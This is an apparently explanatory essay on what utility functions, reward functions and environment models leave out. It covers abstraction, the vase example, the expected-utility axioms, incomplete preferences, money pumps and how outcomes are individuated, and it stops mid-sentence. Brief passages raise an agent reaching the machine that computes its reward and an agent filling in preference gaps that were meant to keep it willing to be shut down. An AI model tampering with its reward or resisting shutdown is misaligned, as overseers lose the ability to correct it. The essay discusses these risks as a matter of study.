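# What utility functions and environment models leave out, and how this changes the behaviour and safety of agents

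## What is a formal model of an agent, and what does it mean for it to discard something?

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a firm, a thermostat or a backgammon program. Theorists describe an agent with three mathematical objects. A utility or reward function measures how good the results of its actions are, a model of the environment describes how the world responds, and a boundary separates the part that chooses from the part that responds. Each object is far simpler than the thing it represents, so many different real situations get the same formal description, and the model discards whatever distinguishes them. This is usually harmless, and models would be useless without it. But the discarded detail can change which action is best, and then an agent that optimises the model perfectly does the wrong thing in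 the world.

Formal models of agents draw mainly on two traditions. The utility function comes from economics and decision theory. The reward function and most of the vocabulary for describing how an agent acts step by step come from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI that studies how a program can learn to act from numerical rewards.

### Actions, observations, policies

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out the interaction in a very general form. Fix a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$. An *action* is a choice the agent can make at one time step, and an *observation* is what reaches the agent in return. A *history* is the whole sequence up to some time:

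$$h_t = a_0\, o_1\, a_1\, o_2 \ldots a_{t-1}\, o_t.$$

An *environment* is a function $e(o \mid h, a)$ that takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A *policy* is a function $\pi(a \mid h)$ that takes the history and returns a probability for each possible next action. Abel and colleagues define the agent as the policy itself.

### Utility and reward

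Nothing so far gives the agent anything to aim at. Economists fill the gap with a *utility function* $u$, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, they weight each number by its probability and add up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a)\, u(x).$$

An agent needs numerical utilities because a ranking of outcomes cannot always settle a choice under uncertainty. In an example from *Values*, an online note on the theory of agents, going left keeps things as they are, while going right leads to something better or something worse. Suppose the bad, neutral and good outcomes have utilities 0, 0.4 and 1, and the two outcomes on the right are equally likely. Going right then has an expected utility of 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the neutral outcome has utility 0.6 instead, going left is better, though the ranking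 of outcomes is the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical result that preferences satisfying their axioms fix the utility function only up to its scale and zero point, so a utility of "4.3" has meaning only in comparison with other utilities.

In reinforcement learning the number arrives at every step instead. A *reward function* $r$ assigns a reward $R_t$ to each step of the interaction, and the agent's task is to make the expected total large. The usual total is the *discounted return*

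$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \ldots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, explain the motive: if an interaction never ends, a plain sum of rewards can be infinite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless stream of rewards of 1 adds up to 10. A task with a natural end, such as a game or a trip, can do without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A return is itself a utility, with a particular shape: it values a whole course of events by adding up values for the steps.

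### States

Histories grow without limit, so most of the field works with states, which are smaller. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor, and the probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" means that rewards and transitions depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the choice of states, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. They trace the MDP to optimal control, a field of engineering that uses the terms "controller" and "plant" for what RL researchers call "agent" and "environment".

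In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state, and many states can produce the same observation. *Agent Design Space*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a delivery robot that looks down a corridor and cannot tell from the view where it is or who is behind the doors. Such an agent must rely on its history. It can summarise that history in a state of its own, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes as $s^\alpha_t = f(h_t)$. The function $f$ generally maps many histories to the same state.

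### A test for harmless loss

The central idea here is an *abstraction*, a many-to-one map $\varphi: X \to Y$ from a set $X$ of detailed descriptions to a set $Y$ of simpler ones. When $\varphi$ maps several detailed descriptions to the same simple one, it discards whatever differs between them.

Now take a question about the detailed descriptions, and write $q(x)$ for its answer when $x$ is the true one. Someone who knows only $\varphi(x)$ can still answer the question exactly when the answer is the same for all the descriptions that $\varphi$ merges:

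$$\varphi(x) = \varphi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; q(x) = q(x').$$

The proof has two cases. If the answers agree within every merged group, we can write the common answer next to each simple description and look it up. If two merged descriptions have different answers, anyone who sees only the simple description must give the same answer for both, and will be wrong about at least one.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives an example that shows both outcomes of the test. An agent in a wide hallway, laid out as a grid, wants to reach the exit at the far end. If all the cells in each row are merged, the model tracks only how far along the hall the agent is, and a hall of $N \times M$ cells shrinks to $M$ states. The merged model is still enough to choose the best move, which is forward from every cell in a row, but not to predict which column the agent will be in afterwards,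 because that differs from cell to cell. Abel points out that even when only one row is merged into a single state, no Markov transition function over the new states can reproduce exactly where each step leads, but the model can still represent good policies.

Whether an abstraction loses anything important depends on the question it is used to answer. *What is Abstraction?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore starts by choosing a set of "queries", then keeps exactly the information relevant to them and discards the rest. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) does something similar in engineering. It builds a simplified state from a chosen list of yes-or-no properties, so two detailed states merge only if they agree on the whole list. This guarantees that the simplified state preserves every listed property, but it may or may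 not preserve others, and designers do not always know in advance which questions they will need the model for.

### The parcel and the vase

A robot has to carry a parcel across a house. The direct route takes 4 steps but breaks a vase, while a detour takes 6 steps and leaves the vase intact. The reward is −1 per step, and because the trip ends, the rewards can be added up without discounting.

If the model records only the robot's position, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the direct route. Suppose instead that breaking the vase subtracts 5 from the score. The direct route now scores −4 − 5 = −9 and the detour still scores −6, so the robot takes the detour. With a penalty of $c$, the robot takes the detour when −4 − $c$ < −6, that is, when $c$ is greater than 2, the score lost to the detour's two extra steps.

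The test can be applied to two houses with the same floor plan, only one of which has a vase on the direct route. A position-only model represents both houses the same way. This is harmless if the question is "Which route is shorter?", because the answer is the same in both. But "Which route should the robot take, if breaking a vase carries a penalty of 5?" has a different answer in each house, and the model gives only one, so its answer must be wrong for one of them. If the robot takes the direct route in the house with the vase, it scores −9 instead of −6. If the penalty were only 1, the direct route would be right in both houses, so whether the omission does harm also depends on the size of the penalty.

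The strict standard for merging states safely in an MDP, called *bisimulation*, requires grouped states to give the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes the general repair for states that merge too much, which is to split them by adding context and accept a larger state space. Here the extra context is a single bit that records whether the vase is whole or broken. Adding this bit alone doesn't change the routes' scores, which stay at −4 and −6 as long as the reward is −1 per step whatever happens to the vase.

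The opposite repair is to leave the vase out of the state but add a penalty of 5 whenever the robot enters the spot where the vase stands. This works for the first trip. But if the vase breaks anyway and the robot has a second parcel to deliver, the direct route should have a total penalty of only 4, since there is nothing left to break, and the model still gives it 9. Position is no longer a Markov state, because the correct penalty also depends on whether the vase has already broken, which position does not record.

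### Why not keep everything?

Adding one bit for the vase at most doubles the number of states, and so does adding one for the cat or the wet floor. Poole and Mackworth note that thirty true-or-false propositions encode 1,073,741,824 states. At this rate, models soon become too large to solve exactly. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states. Its rules are known exactly and its positions satisfy the Markov condition, but Sutton and Barto estimated that solving the equation for its optimal values would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon nonetheless played with exceptional skill. Sutton and Barto add that it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all positions, but this would not have hurt its play against experts if those positions never came up in such games.

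The need to learn limits an agent more tightly than computation does. In the fully general setting, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no summary simpler than the history keeps everything relevant about the past. But an agent with ten actions and ten possible observations has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible histories after only ten steps. Because its history keeps growing, the agent never meets the same one twice, so if it treated each history as a separate situation, it could not apply what it learned in one to the next. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on histories, acknowledges the concern that learning needs some structure or repetition in the environment. An abstraction supplies repetition by treating different histories as the same situation.

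Theorists also simplify models to make proofs possible. For finite MDPs, they can show that an optimal policy always exists and that its values solve a known system of equations. Abel defends his choice of plain state-merging functions on similar grounds, saying that they are perhaps the simplest that allow analysis and that later work can build on results about them.

### Where the information goes

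Information drops out of these models in three places, and the parcel robot can go wrong at any of them.

The first is the objective. However detailed the robot's record of the house, the objective reduces each course of events to one number, and the optimisation does not distinguish between courses with equal numbers. With a reward of −1 per step, a delivery in 4 steps scores the same whether or not the vase is broken.

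The second is the description of the world. Sutton and Barto model a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office, using only two states, high and low battery charge. The model includes the people in the office, the furniture and the location of the cans only through fixed probabilities and average rewards. Even the history-based definition keeps only what passes between the agent and the environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that the environment's workings can be arbitrarily complex. The designer may still treat the environment as only a source of observations with certain probabilities.

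The third is the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto count as environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, which puts a robot's motors and sensors outside the agent. The agent is then only a function from histories to actions. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) says this view "ignores all of the mechanisms" that might produce the behaviour. But the computer that runs the parcel robot's policy is a physical object in the house, and its battery can run flat. Researchers who model the agent as part of its own environment call it an *embedded* agent. Sutton and Barto also place the computation of reward outside the boundary, because reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This is true by definition in the model, but it is true in the house only if the robot has no way to reach the machine that computes its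 reward.

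## What does a utility function keep of a person's preferences?

A designer can choose the parcel robot's numbers freely, but a person's preferences come without numbers, so economists start from the preferences and ask which numbers, if any, describe them. The notation $X \succsim Y$ means that a person likes X at least as much as Y. If $Y \succsim X$ also holds, the person is indifferent between them ($X \sim Y$). If only $X \succsim Y$ holds, the person strictly prefers X ($X \succ Y$).

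An *ordinal* utility function only has to preserve the order of a person's preferences, so $u(X) \geq u(Y)$ exactly when the person finds X at least as good as Y ($X \succsim Y$). For a finite list of options, one exists whenever the preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options, ties included) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). To build one, score each option by how many options on the list it is at least as good as. This counting method fails when there are infinitely many options, such as all possible quantities of bread and wine. In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved that, for ordinary spaces of goods, a utility function still exists if the preferences are also continuous, meaning that when one bundle is strictly better than another, a small enough change to either cannot reverse the ranking.

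Ordinal utility keeps only the order of a person's preferences. If 0, 6 and 10 describe a person's ranking of three holidays, so do their squares, 0, 36 and 100. The sizes of the gaps have no meaning, so it doesn't matter that the middle number is closer to the highest in the first list and closer to the lowest in the second. The order is enough for choosing among outcomes that are certain, but not among gambles, as the choice between going left and going right showed.

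### Preferences over lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns *lotteries*, which give each of several outcomes a known probability. Write $pX + (1-p)Z$ for a lottery that gives X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$.
- **Transitivity:** if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
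- **Independence:** if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every Z and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both sides does not change the preference.
- **Continuity:** if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse than Y, where both mixtures give X and Z some chance.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way is a positive affine transformation of $u$, which means it has the form $v = au + b$ with $a > 0$. Utility of this kind is *cardinal*, meaning that ratios of utility differences are the same in every version, just as ratios of temperature differences are the same in Celsius and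 Fahrenheit.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof constructs the function directly. It assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome $x$ in between, continuity guarantees a probability $u(x)$ such that the person is indifferent between getting $x$ for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $u(x)$ and the worst otherwise. The axioms allow us to replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The probability of the best outcome in this gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the person wants it to be as large as possible.

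Suppose someone prefers a two-week trip to a weekend away, and a weekend away to staying at home. The table shows three sets of utilities for this person, and what each implies about a choice between the weekend and a coin toss for the long trip.

| Home | Weekend | Trip | Chance of the trip that equals the weekend | Expected utility of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 60% | 5 | weekend |
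| 1 | 13 | 21 | 60% | 11 | weekend |
| 0 | 36 | 100 | 36% | 50 | coin toss |

The second row is twice the first plus 1, so both rows give the same ranking of lotteries. The third row keeps the outcomes in the same order but describes a person more willing to gamble.

### Reasons, feelings and other people

The theorem turns preferences among lotteries into numbers, so it leaves out anything about a person that makes no difference to those preferences. Suppose Ann takes the train to Rome because she is afraid of flying, and Ben takes it to reduce his emissions. Their utilities for train and plane can be identical. These utilities are enough to predict which ticket each will buy today, but we can't tell from them that Ann may switch to the plane after reading that flying is safer than driving, while Ben has no reason to.

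A utility function also leaves out strength of feeling. The 60% in the table mixes how much the person would enjoy the weekend with how much they dislike risk. Someone who doesn't mind risk and would enjoy the weekend 60% as much as the long trip would give that figure, but so might someone who would enjoy it only half as much and hates to gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it is legitimate to calculate.

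Utility functions alone also don't determine how to resolve conflicts between people. Suppose Ann's utilities for two plans are 10 and 6, and Ben's are 0 and 3. The first plan has the higher total, 10 to 9. But doubling Ben's utilities describes his preferences equally well and gives the second plan the higher total, 12 to 10. Adding utilities across people requires a further assumption about how their units compare, which preferences among lotteries don't supply.

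### Indifference and having no preference

Completeness rules out a distinction that seems real, between indifference and what Thornley (2023) calls a *preferential gap*. *There are no coherence theorems* illustrates the distinction with two choices. Suppose you have no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, you'll prefer that pot, so you were indifferent before. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg, which means you weren't indifferent, because the extra dollar would then have made you prefer the egg. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

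A utility function cannot represent a gap, in which a person has no preference between the egg and the album and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If the function assigns the two equal utility, it must rank the egg plus a dollar above the album. If it assigns them different utilities, it already ranks one above the other.

Someone who has to choose, and sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, is not necessarily indifferent between them. Thornley points out that indifference and a gap lead to different behaviour once small bonuses are on offer. A gap also differs from not having thought about the matter. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. On this reading, completeness does not require anyone to have an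 opinion about everything in advance, so the limits of human minds don't excuse violating it. The person choosing between the egg and the album violates it because they have compared the two and still rank neither at least as high as the other.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the preference data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because people must generally pick one of two alternatives and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. These forced answers can make a fully rational person look like one whose reasoning is limited.

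Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. In a passage quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), he called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, hard to accept even as a standard for ideal agents. Without it, he could still find a utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the person prefers X to Y. But X may also have the higher expected utility when the person has no preference at all between them.

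Later theories replace the single function with a set of functions. The person prefers X to Y when every function in the set favours X, and leaves the two unranked when the functions disagree. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms yields such a set. The 2026 representation derives one, in general infinite, for a quantum version of the theory.

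An example from Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* can show how a set of utility functions represents preferences, and a drawback of using one. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks in very different ways. Suppose her functions value $m$ marbles and $s$ matchsticks at $wm + (1-w)s$, with one function for every weight $w$ strictly between 0 and 1. One marble plus one matchstick is then worth 1 at every weight, while three marbles are worth $3w$, which is less than 1 when $w$ is below one third and more when it is above. Her functions disagree, so she has no preference between the two options. By the same reasoning, she has none between one of each and three matchsticks. If she is offered a fair coin toss for three marbles or three matchsticks, its expected utility is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 3w + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 3(1-w) = 1.5$ at every weight, so she prefers the toss to one of each. Yet she knows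 beforehand that, however the coin lands, she will get something she does not prefer to the marble and matchstick she gave up.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes the axiom that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. Complete preferences that satisfy the usual axioms always obey it. He proves that when the range of options is rich enough, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence, and he develops a theory that gives up independence. So we cannot drop completeness and keep the rest of the theory unchanged.

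Real preferences may be both incomplete and intransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data on choice under uncertainty in which violations of completeness and transitivity appear together. A set of utility functions cannot reproduce this pattern when a preference requires unanimity among them, because if every function puts X above Y and Y above Z, every function also puts X above Z.

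### Absolute priorities

Some people say that no amount of money could compensate for a death. Taken literally, this is a *lexicographic* preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Such preferences can be complete and transitive, but they violate continuity.

If one good has absolute priority over another and both can come in any quantity, the preferences are not continuous in Debreu's sense, and no utility function can represent them. Suppose some utility function $u$ did. For each amount $x$ of the first good, having one unit of the second is better than having none, so $u(x, 1)$ is greater than $u(x, 0)$ and there is an interval between them. The intervals for different amounts cannot overlap, because more of the first good is always better, whatever the amount of the second. Each interval contains a fraction,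 so each amount $x$ would need a different fraction. But $x$ can be any non-negative real number, and there are more of these than there are fractions, so no such $u$ exists.

An ordinal utility function can represent these preferences when there are only a few options, but expected utility cannot represent them once the options include lotteries. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, and will not accept any chance of death for the sake of the second bar. If death has a utility of 0, one bar 0.999 and two bars 1, a gamble that yields two bars but carries a one-in-two-thousand chance of death has an expected utility of 0.9995. That is higher than the utility of one bar for certain, so maximising expected utility means taking the gamble. One bar must have a utility below 1 because two bars are better, and for any number below 1, a small enough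 risk of death becomes acceptable.

It is doubtful that many people live by such priorities. Anyone who crosses a busy road for a second candy bar accepts some risk of death for it. Gustafsson's own argument against these priorities is that someone who held one would pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however tiny. He finds this a compelling sign of irrationality, though perhaps less compelling than a sure loss. Someone who sincerely holds an absolute priority can reply that this is just what the priority means. A utility function can imitate the priority by giving death a very large penalty, but when the probability of death is small enough, other gains will outweigh the penalty.

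### The Allais choices

The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets and four lotteries with these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

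Many people choose L1 over L2, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They also choose L4 over L3, because the chances of winning are nearly the same (10% and 11%) and the prize is five times larger. No utility function allows both choices. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of the three prizes. The first choice requires

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

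The second requires

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1,$$

which is the exact opposite.

The table shows why independence rules out this pattern. L1 and L2 have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the two pairs are identical, so independence requires the same choice in both. But L1 is a certainty only because of its prize in that column. Expected utility values each prize separately and adds up the results, so it can't account for a feature of the whole lottery, such as being safe. A defender can include the feature in the prizes by treating "nothing, after passing up a sure million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing", but if any redescription is allowed, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

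Independence therefore looks doubtful as a description of what people choose. Its defenders mostly claim instead that a rational person *should* obey it.

### Money pumps

Their main argument is the *money pump*, a series of trades in which someone who violates an axiom pays for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson opens his book with a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that contract, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original contract to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

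A candidate who saw all three offers coming would stop partway, so Gustafsson designs pumps that work on people with foresight. His pump for independence works on someone with a simpler version of the Allais pattern, who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It runs as follows:

1. The person holds a ticket. With probability 2/3 it becomes an even chance of $3 million, and otherwise it is worthless. Overall, this is a one-in-three chance of $3 million.
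2. The exploiter announces that, if the ticket does become the even chance, he will offer to swap it for a sure $1 million. The person foresees accepting, so keeping the ticket really means a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
3. The exploiter also offers, for a small fee, to cancel the later offer. The person prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million even with the fee deducted, and pays.

The person could have had the same lottery without paying by refusing both offers. A resolute person might plan to refuse both and stick to the plan, but would then have to turn down a sure million while preferring it to the gamble they already hold. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference in this way.

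This reply is not available when the preferences are incomplete. Suppose again that you have no preference between the egg and the album, and that you own the egg. In a trade that Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, a trader offers you the album for the egg, and you may accept because you prefer neither. He then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. You have no preference between keeping the album and having the egg with a dollar less, so you may accept again, and you end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less. But nothing forced you to make either trade. Under a rule that Thornley proposes, you never choose an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg, you therefore refuse the second trade and keep the album, which does not go against any of your preferences.

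Thornley also argues that the rule can never force you to act against a preference, provided your strict preferences are transitive and you know which trades are coming. The rule could do this only by forbidding your favourite remaining option and leaving you with something worse. But if your favourite is worse than what you gave up, so is every option you like less. You would have foreseen this and kept what you had.

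Gustafsson agrees that Chang's trades don't force a loss, and builds a pump that does. It exploits the caution of someone who avoids a path that might end worse and cannot end better. You own the egg, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, ending the dealings when you accept one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album, but pay $1 as well.

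We can reason backwards from the fourth offer, which you might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album at a cost of $1 and can't get you anything you prefer to the album, so you would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and you might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1 and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg less $1. So you accept the first offer and pay $1, though you could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

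Thornley's rule stops this pump too. By the fourth offer, you have already turned down the album when it was free, so you won't pay a dollar for it. By the second offer, you have already turned down an option that loses $1, so you won't choose one that loses $2. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to the egg or the album, with no fee for either, so you no longer need to pay as a precaution.

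The dispute is therefore about whether it is reasonable to let past refusals count. Gustafsson thinks it is not, because only the options still open should matter and an offer you have already refused is a sunk cost. Following the rule means treating two identical choices differently because of what happened earlier. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends the view that incomplete preferences can be rational over a sequence of choices, and suggests that the link between preference and rational choice is subtler than theorists usually assume. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, Thornley's claim about behaviour holds, because an advanced artificial agent that follows the rule avoids needless losses without maximising expected utility. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. This is true of the arguments for transitivity and independence in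 the form the theorem needs, but the money pumps against the job candidate's cycle and the lottery pattern above work without that assumption.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences are unstable even if no one exploits them. They imagine two people who share a pizza and change it only when both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. If they start with mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and from anchovy David would veto a swap to pepperoni, so they can stay stuck with mushroom though both prefer pepperoni. They can do better if each agrees in advance to give up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, and some of the mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete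 preferences has an incentive to complete them.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule, under which the agent considers only the next trade. An agent that foresees both trades can accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni. Wentworth objects that real agents don't know which trades will come up. Thornley answers that the agent can use probabilities. If there is an even chance of a later offer of pepperoni, and the agent would accept it with probability $p$, then taking the anchovy is a lottery with a $0.5p$ chance of pepperoni. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom, and whichever it chooses, it has not passed up something it knew to be better.

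*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports this side with a proof that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, with or without uncertainty. The agent does this by choosing among the plans it now finds acceptable, excluding any plan to which it earlier strictly preferred another of those plans. Petersen also shows that if such an agent does not know the structure of the choices ahead, some sets of options always stay unranked, however many choices it faces. This addresses the worry that the agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete.

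These results show that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without loss, but not that it will want to. Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down, but concedes that an agent may have no objection to filling one in. If it comes to prefer the egg to the album, it will choose the egg, which is no worse than the album by its present preferences.

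## Does it matter whether utility is assigned to states or to whole histories?

The representation theorems start from a list of outcomes and give each one a number, but they don't determine what belongs on the list. If utility depends only on how things stand at the end, an apple is the same outcome whether or not it was the last one in the basket, and a delivered parcel is the same outcome whether or not the robot broke a vase on the way and someone replaced it. These can count as different outcomes if utility depends on the whole history.

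### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest looking at a fruit basket. She takes nothing when it holds one apple, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple when it holds two. If $x$ is taking nothing, and $y$ and $z$ are taking each of the apples, she chooses $x$ from $\{x, y\}$ but $y$ from $\{x, y, z\}$. No utility function on these three options allows both choices, since the first requires $u(x) > u(y)$ and the second $u(y) > u(x)$. Yet her behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows about table manners. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

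In another of his cases, the menu carries information. You would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, you stay at home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, point out that "tea" is one item on the menu but covers two possible consequences: tea in a house where people take cocaine and tea in a house where they don't. If you rank staying at home between the two, the offer of cocaine changes your choice by changing which kind of tea you expect, while your ranking stays the same.

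The guest at the dinner table cares about the act of taking, and she learns nothing from the second apple. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls the end result alone the *culmination outcome*, and the end result together with how it came about, including who chose it, the *comprehensive outcome*. At a garden party, you might be delighted if the host led you to the most comfortable chair, but you wouldn't rush to claim it yourself. You end up in the best chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

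### Splitting outcomes

The philosopher John Broome replies that such choices are consistent once we describe the outcomes finely enough. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. This looks like the job candidate's cycle. Broome splits "home" into two outcomes, home after turning down Rome ($H_R$) and home after turning down the mountains ($H_M$). Maurice's ranking is then

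$$H_R \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ H_M,$$

which contains no cycle. The dinner guest becomes consistent in the same way if "taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" are different outcomes.

Broome himself saw that this method is too permissive, because it can make anyone's preferences consistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for no reason. If we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", the cycle disappears. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting the outcomes makes Herb as consistent as Maurice. If there is no limit on splitting, any preferences can satisfy transitivity, just as they could satisfy independence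 in the Allais case, and falling for a money pump no longer shows that someone is irrational. The job candidate who paid $60 to get back his original contract could say that a contract he has returned to is a different outcome from one he never left.

There must therefore be some limit on splitting outcomes. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice plausibly makes staying at home worse, but nothing about Volkswagen makes Fiat shares worse for a man who cares only about returns. This limit gives up the idea, usually traced to David Hume, that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent. Someone now has to judge which preferences are reasonable before the axioms can apply.

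That judgement can be hard to make. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly justifies the split if it makes staying at home worse. But whether it does seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which was the original question.

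James Dreier, another philosopher, would ask Maurice instead of judging for him. If Maurice really cares about cowardice, he should prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering, although nobody could ever offer him that choice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the case of Mauricette. Her preferences form the same cycle, but for her Rome is the option that changes with the alternative. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer the mountains to home whatever else was on offer, and so fail Dreier's test. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about,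 and that finding this description is a separate task.

Impossible options are also a problem for the theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that one well-known representation theorem requires preferences over every way of pairing circumstances with outcomes. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must have preferences about an option that delivers it on a cold day. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more of these impossible options.

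Bossert and Suzumura avoid splitting by recording the norm separately, as a list of the options it forbids on each menu. The guest's list has one entry, the apple in the basket that holds only one. Her choice then only has to be the best of the permitted options, so a single ranking explains both her choices. But if we infer the list from behaviour, it is as flexible as Broome's splits. We could forbid every option the person passes up, and then even a ranking that puts all options level would fit any behaviour. The norm therefore has to come from some other source, such as knowledge of manners, which supports Sen's conclusion.

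Filipović prefers to keep descriptions of outcomes coarse and give up the claim that transitivity is required of everyone in every situation. It could be required of investors like Herb but not of holidaymakers like Maurice. This keeps the axiom strong where it applies, but someone must still decide which cases those are.

### Every policy maximises something

The same flexibility has a sharper form for artificial agents. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks one definite action after every history. Give each complete history $h$ the utility

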